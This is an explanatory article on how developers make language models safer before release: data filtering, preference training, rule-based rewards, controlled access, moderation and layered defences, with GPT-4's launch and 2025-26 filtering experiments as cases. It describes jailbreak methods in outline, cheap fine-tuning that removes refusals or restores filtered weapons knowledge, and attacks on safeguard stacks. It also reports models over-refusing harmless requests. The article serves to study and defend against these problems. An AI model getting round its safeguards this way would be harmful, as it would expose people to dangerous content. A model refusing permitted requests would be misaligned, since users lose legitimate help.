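# Safety measures before the release of a large language model: data filtering, preference training, rule-based rewards, controlled access and moderation

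## What is done to a language model before release

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. A developer trains it on a vast amount of text, and abilities such as writing software or explaining a disease emerge from that training. Harmful abilities emerge in the same way. For example, a model that has learned enough about viruses to help with a vaccine may also have learned things that would help someone spread an infection.

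Developers take safety measures at several points between collecting the training text and opening the service to the public. They filter the text, train the model on people's judgements of its answers, grade its answers against written rules, limit who may use it, and screen both users' prompts and the model's answers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used all of these measures for its model GPT-4 in 2023. People in the field call each measure a layer, and relying on several layers at once defence in depth.

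### From raw text to a public service

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts for policymakers, describes development as a series of stages that starts with data. Developers gather text from across the internet, remove duplicates and clean up what is left. At this stage they can also use data filtering to remove chosen kinds of text before training begins. Automated classifiers can pick out documents on topics such as weapons development, while cruder filters look for particular words. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, points to two difficulties with filtering. Text that teaches a model about dangerous pathogens also teaches it about vaccines, and a model can combine individually harmless facts into something dangerous.

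In pre-training, the next step, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in this very large dataset. When it makes mistakes, the training procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no reliable tendency to follow instructions or refuse requests.

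Those tendencies come from post-training, all the later training that shapes how the model answers. Developers train the model to imitate example answers, including some refusals. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. With a rule-based reward, a language model called a grader instead scores each answer by checking it against written rules. These rules implement the developer's content policy, which defines the requests and outputs the developer disallows.

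Post-training changes how a model answers far more than what it knows. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document for that model, warns that the capabilities of the pre-trained model "remain latent" after post-training. A user may still reach them with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should prevent. Some jailbreaks are simple, such as translating a request into a language that is rare in the training data, or splitting it into pieces that each look innocent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many current models resist most known methods, but people keep finding new ones, and one crowdsourcing project gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

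The developer then builds a service around the model. Most users type into an app or have their own software send requests through an application programming interface (API). The developer's computers run the model and return the answer, so these users never handle the weights. This arrangement, known as structured access, lets the developer decide who gets an account, what the account can do and when to close it. The developer can also add moderation classifiers, models that score prompts or answers for disallowed content, and employ people to review suspicious use.

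These layers act on a request in a different order from the one in which the developer built them. Suppose someone asks for help growing a dangerous pathogen. The service first checks whether the account may use this model. A classifier may then score the request. If the request passes, the model may refuse it because of its post-training. If the model does answer, it can draw only on what it learned in training, what it can infer and what the user has supplied, so the data filtering done many months earlier affects what it can say. A second classifier may block the answer before it reaches the user. A human reviewer usually comes last and can still close the account, but by then the user may already have the answer.

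### Measures in the model and measures around it

Data filtering and post-training change the weights, so every copy of the model keeps their effects. Access rules, classifiers and human review are part of the service, separate from the weights. This difference matters most for an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Someone who runs such a model on their own machine faces no account check, and no classifier unless they install one. The developer cannot see what they ask or recall the model.

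A downloaded model still has its trained refusals, but they are easy to remove. The Frontier Model Forum notes that further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo them. Filtering the training data looks more durable because the user has to supply the missing knowledge, though they can still do so through further training or in the prompt.

Even when only the developer has the weights, measures outside the model are useful because developers can adjust them, such as by changing classifier settings, for each product, while a refusal trained into the weights affects every product that uses the model. OpenAI gave the example of the sentence "I will kill you", which is unacceptable from a chatbot for children but may be fine in a story. A model that refuses reliably still leaves less for classifiers and reviewers to catch, so developers have good reason to want both.

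The developer finishes data filtering and post-training for a given version of the model before releasing it. Access rules, classifiers and review procedures are also prepared and tested beforehand, but they take effect only once people use the service. The decision to release therefore depends partly on a prediction of how well they will work.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's rules for capabilities that could cause severe harm. Before OpenAI releases a model above a set danger threshold, an internal group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and advises the leadership, which decides. The framework lists claims that OpenAI might use to argue that its safeguards against malicious users are sufficient. One is that the model refuses harmful tasks and withstands jailbreaks, which testers can largely check before release. OpenAI might also claim that monitoring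 will stop misuse before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or that the people with access will not use the model dangerously. Tests can make these two claims more or less believable, but both are predictions about what will happen after release.

Red teams, the people or models assigned to find a system's failures before others do, carry out much of the testing before release. They need to know what the model could do if it didn't refuse, as well as how hard its refusals are to bypass. OpenAI therefore measures dangerous capabilities on a version that almost never refuses. Developers often use a helpful-only model for this, which is trained to follow instructions but given no safety training.

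A high result can change the conditions of release. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that its Astra model was the first to reach the company's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that the model needed stronger safeguards. Some safeguards now begin well before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes sandboxes (closed computing environments) for models still in research and close monitoring of models that only the company's staff use.

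### Two kinds of error

Every layer can let harm through, and every layer can block legitimate use. A moderation classifier shows the trade most plainly. It gives each item a score, and the developer chooses the score above which the service steps in. Lowering that cut-off raises recall, the share of harmful items caught. It normally also raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless items wrongly flagged. (Precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, depends as well on how rare harmful requests are.)

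The other layers have no such setting, but they involve the same trade-off. Filtering out too much virology leaves a model of little use to a vaccine researcher. Strict account checks turn honest people away, and reviewers may suspend someone who was studying the model's safety. The typical mistake in post-training is over-refusal, which means refusing a request that the content policy allows. OpenAI saw this in an early version of GPT-4, which refused innocuous requests and hedged too much.

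How many harmless requests a developer should accept blocking in order to stop harmful ones depends on how serious the harm would be. An insulting joke that occasionally gets through does little damage, but a single missed request involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons could lead to very serious harm, so a developer may reasonably accept wrongly blocking more chemistry questions.

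### What a second layer adds

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes the complaint that "Everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The usual argument for layers is a calculation that depends on an assumption.

If two safety layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, the first lets through 100 out of 1,000. If the second layer's failures are independent of the first's, it misses 10% of those 100, so 10 requests, or 1% of the total, get past both. But if the same 100 requests defeat both layers, all 100 get through and the second layer adds no protection.

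Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the cases in between. If the layers miss shares $a$ and $b$ of the same set of requests, the share that gets past both is

$$ab + \rho\,s_a s_b, \qquad \text{with } s_a = \sqrt{a - a^2} \text{ and } s_b = \sqrt{b - b^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures: 0 when the failures are independent, and 1 when they always coincide. With both miss rates at 10%, the expression reduces to $0.01 + 0.09\rho$. A correlation of only 0.2 gives 2.8%, nearly three times the independent figure, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%.

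The more safety techniques a developer combines, the more the risk of them all failing together depends on whether their failures are correlated. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion times if the failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated.

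Two layers that make independent errors catch more harmful requests than two that make the same errors, but they also block more harmless ones. If each layer has a 10% false positive rate and the errors are independent, then out of 1,000 harmless requests the first layer blocks 100 and the second blocks 90 of the remaining 900, for a total of 190. If both layers make the same mistakes, they block only 100.

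Real layers are probably not independent. They often protect the same model, so an input that makes the model behave unusually may upset several of them at once. An attacker can also look for a weakness they share. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards, including a classifier, filters for odd-looking text and probes that read the model's internal activity. They attacked each one separately and compared which of 100 harmful requests got through. The lists overlapped, but two runs of the same attack on a model with no safeguard overlapped about as much, with a correlation of 0.62. Much of the shared failure occurs because some requests are easier to get answered than others. The 0.62 cannot be used in the formula above, because the attack wrote new prompts for each safeguard, while the formula requires both layers to face the same prompts.

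In their tests of the whole stack, more attacks succeeded than the combined results for single safeguards had predicted, in every comparison precise enough to tell. The stack also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with a predicted 60%. One classifier provided most of the protection, cutting the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference. A second kind of attack, using a thirtieth of the search budget, got past that classifier 19% of the time. The models tested were small and several years old, and many of the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones, so these percentages cannot be assumed to hold for a commercial service. They are still a reason not to judge a system by its number of safeguards.

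Safety layers that work on different things are more likely to fail on different requests. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) combined data filtering with circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts the model's internal processing when it heads towards harmful content. The combination was better than filtering alone at resisting attacks that place examples in the prompt. Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour a less reliable technique if its failures are less correlated with those of other techniques. For example, if a first layer misses 10% of harmful requests, adding a second that independently misses 30% leaves 3% unblocked, while adding one that misses the same 10% as the first leaves 10% unblocked.

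## GPT-4 in 2023: a launch that used every layer

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. It was far more capable than GPT-3.5, the model ChatGPT had used until then. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%. OpenAI applied every kind of safety measure to GPT-4 and described them in its system card. The launch therefore illustrates how the layers fit together, but much less about what each one contributed can be learned from it, because OpenAI mostly measured their combined result.

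### From August 2022 to March 2023

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later. It said it spent six of those months on safety research, risk assessment and repeated revision. One reason was the fear that launching GPT-4 would speed up a race between AI companies and lower safety standards. OpenAI asked forecasters with good track records how different launch plans would affect such a race. They predicted that a further six-month delay or a quieter announcement would slow it. OpenAI did not say how far it acted on these forecasts.

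In August OpenAI also began recruiting its outside red team, which grew to more than 50 people from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law and healthcare. They tested early versions of the model and later versions that had some of the safety measures in place, and OpenAI used their findings to revise it. Testers working on weapons put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours with no loss of accuracy. But its longer technical answers were often vague or wrong, and the testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. The cybersecurity testers found that it could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks that used them.

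OpenAI acknowledged several gaps in its red teaming. Most testers had ties to English-speaking Western countries, many were highly educated, and they probably looked for risks that already worried academics and AI companies. Some also had no access to the final model. One of these was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that tested whether earlier versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves to new computers and gather resources without help. The versions it tried could not, but ARC was unable to train them further for the task, and OpenAI said the final model had improved in some of the areas that had limited the earlier versions.

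The Federation of American Scientists (2023) compared OpenAI's safety work with a US government framework for managing AI risk. It quoted ARC, which had called its own testing "insufficient for many reasons". Aviv Ovadya, another tester, concluded that red teaming alone was not enough.

### GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch

The system card compares two versions of the model. OpenAI had trained GPT-4-early to follow instructions, with minimal safety measures. GPT-4-launch had further training to make it more helpful and less harmful. The early version served much the same purpose as a helpful-only model.

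OpenAI left out the base model, which has had no post-training, because the expert testers had trouble getting it to show the behaviour they were looking for. A base model continues text, and it treats a question as more text to continue. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that the base model needed careful prompting even to answer questions. If such a model fails to give dangerous instructions, a tester can't easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or the prompt was badly worded.

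OpenAI published answers from the early and launch versions side by side. When asked how to make a dangerous chemical at home, the early version gave steps and the launch version declined. The later version also answered some questions that the early one had refused. In an example from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), an early version refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, while the later version warned about smoking and then suggested places to buy them.

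OpenAI chose these examples to illustrate particular harms, so they show that the model's behaviour changed but not how often. They also cannot show what data filtering achieved, because both versions presumably came from the same pre-training and any effect of the filter would be present in both.

### The layers in order

Before pre-training GPT-4, OpenAI used classifiers and a list of words to find and remove documents that were very likely to contain inappropriate erotic content. It also removed personal information where it could. It described no similar filter for text about weapons or cybercrime, so the later layers had to prevent dangerous answers on those subjects.

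The amount of text the erotic-content filter removed is unknown. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), a university research centre's assessment of the company's disclosures about GPT-4, gave OpenAI credit for describing the filter but none for disclosing the size or sources of its training data. OpenAI had withheld those details, citing competition and safety.

OpenAI shaped the model's answers mainly through RLHF, with contractors judging the answers according to the company's instructions. It told them to reward refusals of certain kinds of request and suitable answers to sensitive questions, such as those about medicine or law. Where the instructions were unclear, the model could learn unwanted behavior. OpenAI reported that after RLHF its models could still give advice on committing crimes and could also refuse too often.

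OpenAI used rule-based rewards to correct both mistakes. A copy of GPT-4 graded the model's responses, and its grades became an extra reward during training. The model earned this reward for refusing prompts that OpenAI knew to be harmful and for not refusing those it knew to be safe. To teach the model to distinguish harmful requests from safe ones, OpenAI had its models rewrite disallowed requests into permitted ones that were as similar as possible, then used the grader to discourage refusals of the new versions. Because the grader and the model in training were both GPT-4, a request that misled one might also mislead the other.

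OpenAI then controlled access. Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus could use GPT-4 up to a cap, developers joined a waiting list for the API, and only one partner could send the model images. OpenAI set these limits partly because it expected to be short of computing capacity. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) explains that keeping the model on the company's own service also served safety, because the company could watch for misuse, act on it and adapt its safeguards to the ways people actually misused the model.

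The usage policies prohibited, among other things, malware, fraud, high-volume political campaigning and use in high-risk government decisions such as asylum decisions. Automated systems used trained classifiers and hand-written rules to detect content that might break these policies. OpenAI had found that GPT-4 could speed up the development of such classifiers. Human reviewers checked that the classifiers were blocking the right content and studied how people used the service. OpenAI could warn, temporarily suspend or, in severe cases, ban users who repeatedly sent prohibited prompts. Staff also investigated unusual API traffic to find kinds of abuse that the policies had not anticipated.

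### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. On sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice or self-harm, it followed company policy 29% more often. The test prompts were difficult ones, written to draw out unsafe or sensitive answers.

Both percentages are relative, so they don't show how often GPT-4 failed. An 82% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to 9%, or from 5% to 0.9%. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2023), gave an absolute figure in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, saying that GPT-4 refused to generate disallowed content "more than 99% of the time". He did not describe the prompts used to measure this. Even a 1% failure rate would matter on a service with millions of users, especially if some of them could keep rewording a request until it worked.

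The third result came from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of about 100,000 sentence fragments from the web. A model continues each fragment, and researchers count how often the continuation is toxic. GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. Because the test measures how a model continues web text, it gives little idea of how the model would respond to someone determined to get harmful text out of it.

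OpenAI also had human raters compare GPT-4's answers with GPT-3.5's on 5,214 prompts from real users, and they preferred GPT-4's 70.2% of the time. But OpenAI had first removed prompts with disallowed or sensitive content, so the comparison left out many of the subjects on which over-refusal was most likely.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a single layer. GPT-3.5 was a different, weaker model that had also gone through RLHF. Some of the 82% reduction may have come from rule-based rewards, some from better preference data, and some from GPT-4's greater ability to understand what its trainers wanted. To separate these effects, OpenAI could have trained several versions of GPT-4, each with one safety step missing, and given them all the same prompts. OpenAI did say that the combined steps made GPT-4 safer than versions without them, but its headline figures all compared GPT-4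 with GPT-3.5. It published no results for the layers outside the model, such as the number of accounts suspended, the share of violations caught or the rate of false alarms.

It is also unclear how far the results apply beyond OpenAI's own prompts. OpenAI (2023) attributed the 82% figure on its product page to "our internal evaluations", and the company had built its tests around the same kinds of content that its safety training targeted.

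Outside researchers got different results with other questions. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave both models a set of sensitive questions. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 directly answered 21% of them, compared with 2% for GPT-3.5. With the June versions the order had reversed, at 5% for GPT-4 and 8% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI's 82% figure came from different prompts, so these results don't refute it, but they are a good reason not to treat it as a general measure of how much safer GPT-4 was.

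### The limits OpenAI admitted

OpenAI had tried to reduce over-refusal, and an outside test suggests that it largely succeeded on simple questions. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes 250 safe questions that superficially resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill weeds in a garden. GPT-4 fully refused 16 of them (6.4%) and partly refused another 2%. Meta's Llama 2, with its original standing instructions, fully refused 38%. Thirteen of GPT-4's 16 full refusals were responses to requests for private details about fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. GPT-4 also refused all but one of 200 unsafe questions. However, Röttger and colleagues tested it later in 2023, using short questions, and did not try to trick it.

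Excessive hedging was harder to remove. Some versions of GPT-4 hedged when asked whether women should be allowed to vote, and OpenAI said the released model still tended to hedge. The company worried that cautious wording might lead people to trust the model too much, and that they might pay less attention to its warnings over time.

A larger gap was that OpenAI had not thoroughly tested its safety measures in languages other than English. It had designed, built and tested them mostly in English and from a US-centred point of view, and it expected mistakes as a result, such as classifying text as hateful when people in another culture would not see it that way. Yet on a translated test of knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-4 did better in 24 of 26 languages, including Welsh and Swahili, than GPT-3.5 had done in English. Many people would therefore find the model useful in languages for which OpenAI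 had little evidence that the safeguards worked.

Jailbreaks also remained, although OpenAI had made GPT-4 more robust by asking some of its labelers to try to get around the model's safety training and then training on the results. *DecodingTrust* (2023), an outside assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, found that both had become much less toxic in ordinary use. Under adversarial instructions, though, both produced highly toxic text, and GPT-4's was worse than GPT-3.5's, the reverse of their order on RealToxicityPrompts. A plausible explanation is that GPT-4 was better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

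OpenAI's tests suggest that post-training left GPT-4's underlying capabilities largely intact, so a successful jailbreak could reach them. On the multiple-choice exam questions OpenAI tried, the base model and the RLHF version did equally well on average, but RLHF made the model's confidence a less reliable guide to whether its answers were right. OpenAI concluded that changes to the model had to be combined with usage policies and monitoring, the two layers for which it had published no results.

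OpenAI decided for itself that this was enough to launch. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that AI companies could mostly judge for themselves how much risk was acceptable, and the US government's voluntary risk framework set no limit. Amba Kak, who led the AI Now Institute, a research group, wanted regulators to make companies prove that a system would do no harm before releasing it. OpenAI's evidence fell well short of that standard. OpenAI had shown that GPT-4 misbehaved less often than GPT-3.5 on the company's own tests, and it acknowledged that people could still get around the safeguards.

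## Dataset filtering: two 2025 experiments on weapons-related text

OpenAI published nothing on the effects of removing erotic text from GPT-4's training data. Measuring them would have required pre-training a second, unfiltered model, which is expensive. In August 2025 two groups published comparisons of filtered and unfiltered models. Both groups removed weapons-related text from the training data, then tested how much knowledge of the subject remained in the models.

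### A word list and a classifier

The more fully documented experiment is *Deep Ignorance*, by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI (a research group that releases open models), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They wanted a model that knew ordinary biology but lacked the knowledge most relevant to biological weapons. To tell the two apart, they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of exam questions that comes with a collection of 24,453 scientific papers. This material is close to dangerous knowledge but fairly harmless in itself, so researchers can publish work on it.

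The team first built a word list. A language model read 15,231 of the papers and picked out scientific terms that rarely appear in general text. After a second check and the removal of terms that were also common in ordinary biology papers, 6,178 terms remained. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the training data. The rest went to a classifier.

The word list took little compute to apply but was crude, with terms such as "coronaviruses", "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells". On a set of labelled documents it had a recall of 98% but a precision of only 44%. Its precision on ordinary web text must have been much lower, because relevant documents are far rarer there. The classifier was used to identify harmless documents that the list had flagged, so that they could be kept. It was a version of ModernBERT, a small model suited to classifying text,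 which the team had trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. They set it to remove any document that it gave more than about a 1% chance of being relevant. When they raised the cut-off to 50%, the word list and classifier together removed less than 1% of pre-training documents.

Building and running even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added only 0.83% to the computation needed to train the model. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips.

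### What the filtered models still knew

The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The last 50 billion came from a mix with more instructional and specialist text. One model trained on unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, the team used only the word list and deleted every document it flagged, which was 8.42% of pre-training documents. For the "weak filter" model, they used the word list alone for the first 500 billion tokens and added the classifier for the rest. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so a filtered model could not score worse because it had trained on less text.

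Each WMDP question has four possible answers, so guessing should score 25%, but the team found that always picking the longest answer scored 46%. They made two harder versions of the biology test. For one, they removed questions that three other language models had answered correctly from the answer options alone. For the other, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the options together.

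| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list throughout ("strong") | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens ("weak") | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When the team scored each answer separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple-choice questions, they kept some of their advantage over chance, perhaps because a model can learn general test-taking tricks without knowing the subject.

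Filtering did little harm to the model's other abilities. On MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, the strong filter lowered the score by 1.7 points and the weak filter by 0.1. The weak filter's higher average on general tests comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model guesses the last word of a passage, so it is poor evidence that filtering improves a model. The team deleted a twelfth of the documents, most of them probably harmless, with strikingly little damage, and came to think that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much.

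### Ten thousand steps of further training

To test how easily someone with the weights could restore the missing knowledge, the team trained their models on the WMDP papers, the source of the exam questions. Two passes through the papers took about 10,000 steps (each step is one adjustment of the weights) and 305 million tokens.

The filtered models improved during the attack but still scored below the unfiltered model at the end. Circuit-breaking, which the team applied after pre-training, lost its effect early in the same attack. It also failed when the team trained the model on Wikipedia articles that contained no weapons material, but that training left the filtered models' scores on the biology test unchanged.

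Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier safeguards, which attackers could undo within several hundred, but it is still cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the computing cost of one such attack at about $50. They treated this as the price of reversing the filter, a slight overstatement because the filtered models had not fully caught up. However, an attacker who can pay for 10,000 steps can probably afford twice as many.

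*Deep Ignorance* replies that suitable text would be harder to get than computing time. WMDP's makers spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests, and text about real weapons would require rarer expertise. This is a fair point, though the $200,000 also paid for the exam questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and the papers came from PubMed, a public database of medical research. The team claims only that the models resist tampering, and doesn't expect a filter to withstand unlimited training on suitable text.

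### Anthropic's experiment: from 33.7% to 30.8%

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its experiment on 19 August 2025. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) set out to remove information about all CBRN weapons and compared six ways of finding it.

The method that needed the least computing power counted how often a document mentioned names from a list of dangerous items. FastText, which also needed little, learned from labelled examples which words and pairs of words were signs of harmful text. Another method compared how well two language models predicted a document, one ordinary and one specialised in CBRN text. If the specialised model did much better, the document was probably about weapons. The remaining methods used a "constitution", a written description of what counts as harmful. The team either gave it to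 a large model as an instruction or trained a small model on labelled examples to classify text. Anthropic also uses classifiers of this kind to screen conversations with its released models.

To compare the methods, the team needed documents already known to be harmful or harmless. They had none, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. Its answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions served as harmless documents, and a helpful-only version's answers to WMDP questions served as harmful ones. The team then scored most of the methods by F1, which combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1. Sonnet with written instructions scored highest, at 0.96, followed by the small trained classifier, at 0.94.

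Running Sonnet over the whole training set would have cost too much, so the team used the small classifier and tried adding the instructed model as a second step. When they pre-trained models on the filtered data, the combination that should have been the most accurate did worse than the small classifier alone, and even slightly raised the model's score on the weapons questions.

The lead of 0.02 on synthetic documents did not predict which filter would work. One likely reason is that the synthetic documents were too uniform. One model wrote them all as answers to exam-style questions, while a real training set contains text of every kind, and the dangerous part may be only a few lines of a long document. The team also suspected that harmfulness is hard to define in an instruction, and that a classifier trained on labelled examples can learn distinctions that nobody has managed to write down.

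With the small classifier alone, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction, though the difference is only 2.9 percentage points. The larger figure comes from subtracting the 25% that a model would get by guessing. The unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model 5.8, and

$$\frac{8.7 - 5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.33.$$

Subtracting chance is reasonable because if a model can answer a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, it will score $k + (1-k)/4$. A score of 33.7% then corresponds to a share of about 11.6%, and a score of 30.8% to about 7.7%, a loss of one third. The same calculation for *Deep Ignorance* gives a loss of 42% for the strong filter on multiple choice and 50% for the weak one.

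But 11.6% is not much knowledge to start with, and a filter that removes a third of a weak model's knowledge may remove a larger or smaller share of a strong model's. Anthropic described the model only as medium-sized. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on their tests of general knowledge, science, code, prose and mathematics, although the mathematics results were noisy. They did not test whether further training would restore the missing knowledge.

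### Information in the prompt, and science with two uses

*Deep Ignorance* also tested what happens when the prompt supplies the missing knowledge, using 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant one. Circuit-breaking helped because it interferes with the model's reasoning about the subject wherever the information comes from. But no combination of defences withstood both further training and access to the abstract.

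This weakness matters more for a model that can search the web, since it can fetch the missing information itself. The team argues that someone who can find the right paper may not need the model. That is true of simple facts, but less so of tasks that require finding, comparing and applying many papers. A company that runs its own service could also use the weakness by letting the model consult a database only for approved biologists.

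Dangerous science is also hard to separate from useful science. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published attempts and concluded that filters worked best when they removed a whole scientific or engineering field. Filters aimed at narrow topics did not give lasting protection. Cybersecurity may be especially difficult, because defenders need to understand the flaws that attackers exploit.

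An Anthropic employee who works on misuse has since said the company found that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had little effect, and that removing enough to make a real difference would probably also have removed a great deal of ordinary chemistry and biology. Anthropic preferred to rely on classifiers around the model. The employee gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how good the filters were or how much useful knowledge they removed.

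The tests are another reason for caution, because WMDP measures whether a model can recognise facts that are close to dangerous ones. Making a weapon would also involve planning, laboratory technique and fixing failed experiments, none of which a multiple-choice exam measures well. The *Deep Ignorance* models also lacked the post-training that turns a model into a useful assistant. Their low scores are good evidence that a filter can keep facts out of a model, but much weaker evidence about how much it would hinder a person with a capable assistant and an internet connection.

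### What word lists take with them

Filtering by word list ignores context, and its mistakes can affect some people more than others. The best-known case is C4, a large collection of web text for training language models. Its makers dropped every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. The list, originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions, included "sex" as well as slurs.

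In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge and colleagues examined how this rule had affected pages that mentioned minority identities and pages probably written in dialects of English other than white American English. They found that the list had disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. This could happen because a page of health advice for gay men may contain the same words as pornography, and people sometimes use slurs about their own group without hostility. A model trained on the remaining text has less chance to learn how these people write or what concerns them.

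Requiring two terms, as *Deep Ignorance* did, and sending flagged pages to a classifier should reduce such mistakes. The underlying problem is that the filter must still keep or delete a whole document, even if only one sentence is objectionable.

### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried filtering out only the medical words in a document. If a news story about indoor farming mentions *E. coli* in one sentence, for example, their classifier marks the medical tokens, and the model either gets no training signal from them or sees a blank marker in their place. The rest of the story stays in the training data.

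The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving knowledge of biology. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering documents did. The largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on medical exam questions after either kind of filtering. But those trained with token filtering gave far fewer correct written answers to patients' questions than those trained with document filtering, and some repeated themselves.

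In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both effects grew as the models got larger. This is encouraging for filtering, because larger models might be better at inferring the missing knowledge from the remaining text.

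Token filtering was also harder to undo. Restoring the largest model's medical ability took 13 times as many tokens of further training as reversing a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to erase knowledge after pre-training. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as many. That advantage is much smaller than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, though the two studies used different models and post-training methods, so their ratios are not directly comparable.

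### Larger models and removable knowledge

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Filtering set larger models back further on the removed subjects, while the loss on other subjects stayed small. However, they mainly wanted a way to avoid training separate models for different users.

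Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. The article describes an alternative that adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, the virology module learns from the text while the developer freezes the general-purpose weights for all or part of the time. The developer can later delete the module for the public and keep it for a biosecurity laboratory. With four subjects, one training run gives 16 possible combinations of kept and deleted modules.

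Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering, and the removed knowledge was about as hard to restore with a small amount of further training. Deletion may also work better than filtering when some documents are mislabelled, since *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found that a related method removed knowledge more effectively in that case. Even an unlabelled document tends to update the part of the network that already handles its subject. Anthropic has not used removable modules in any of its released models and isn't sure it ever will.

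Maiwald and colleagues got the least encouraging result, using protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text. Scientists use these models to study and design proteins, and developers often release the weights. The team trained models with up to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering again had more effect on larger models. But further training on the missing proteins, for about $80 or less, restored the largest model's performance at predicting viral sequences.

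The filter's effect also varied widely between viruses. When the team tested how well their largest filtered model predicted the effects of mutations, most of the loss in performance was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. There was almost no loss for the influenza family. A developer who looked only at the average could wrongly conclude that the filter had worked for influenza.

All of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Casper and colleagues point out that larger models may need more thorough filtering if they can learn more from the few documents the filter misses. The experiments on models of up to 5 billion parameters suggest that filtering remains effective as models grow, but they can't establish whether this holds at a hundred times that size.

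### Should a developer filter toxic text?

Filtering may be the wrong approach for some kinds of text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that a model trained on some toxic text is easier to make polite. They trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean text from C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, up to a quarter of the total.

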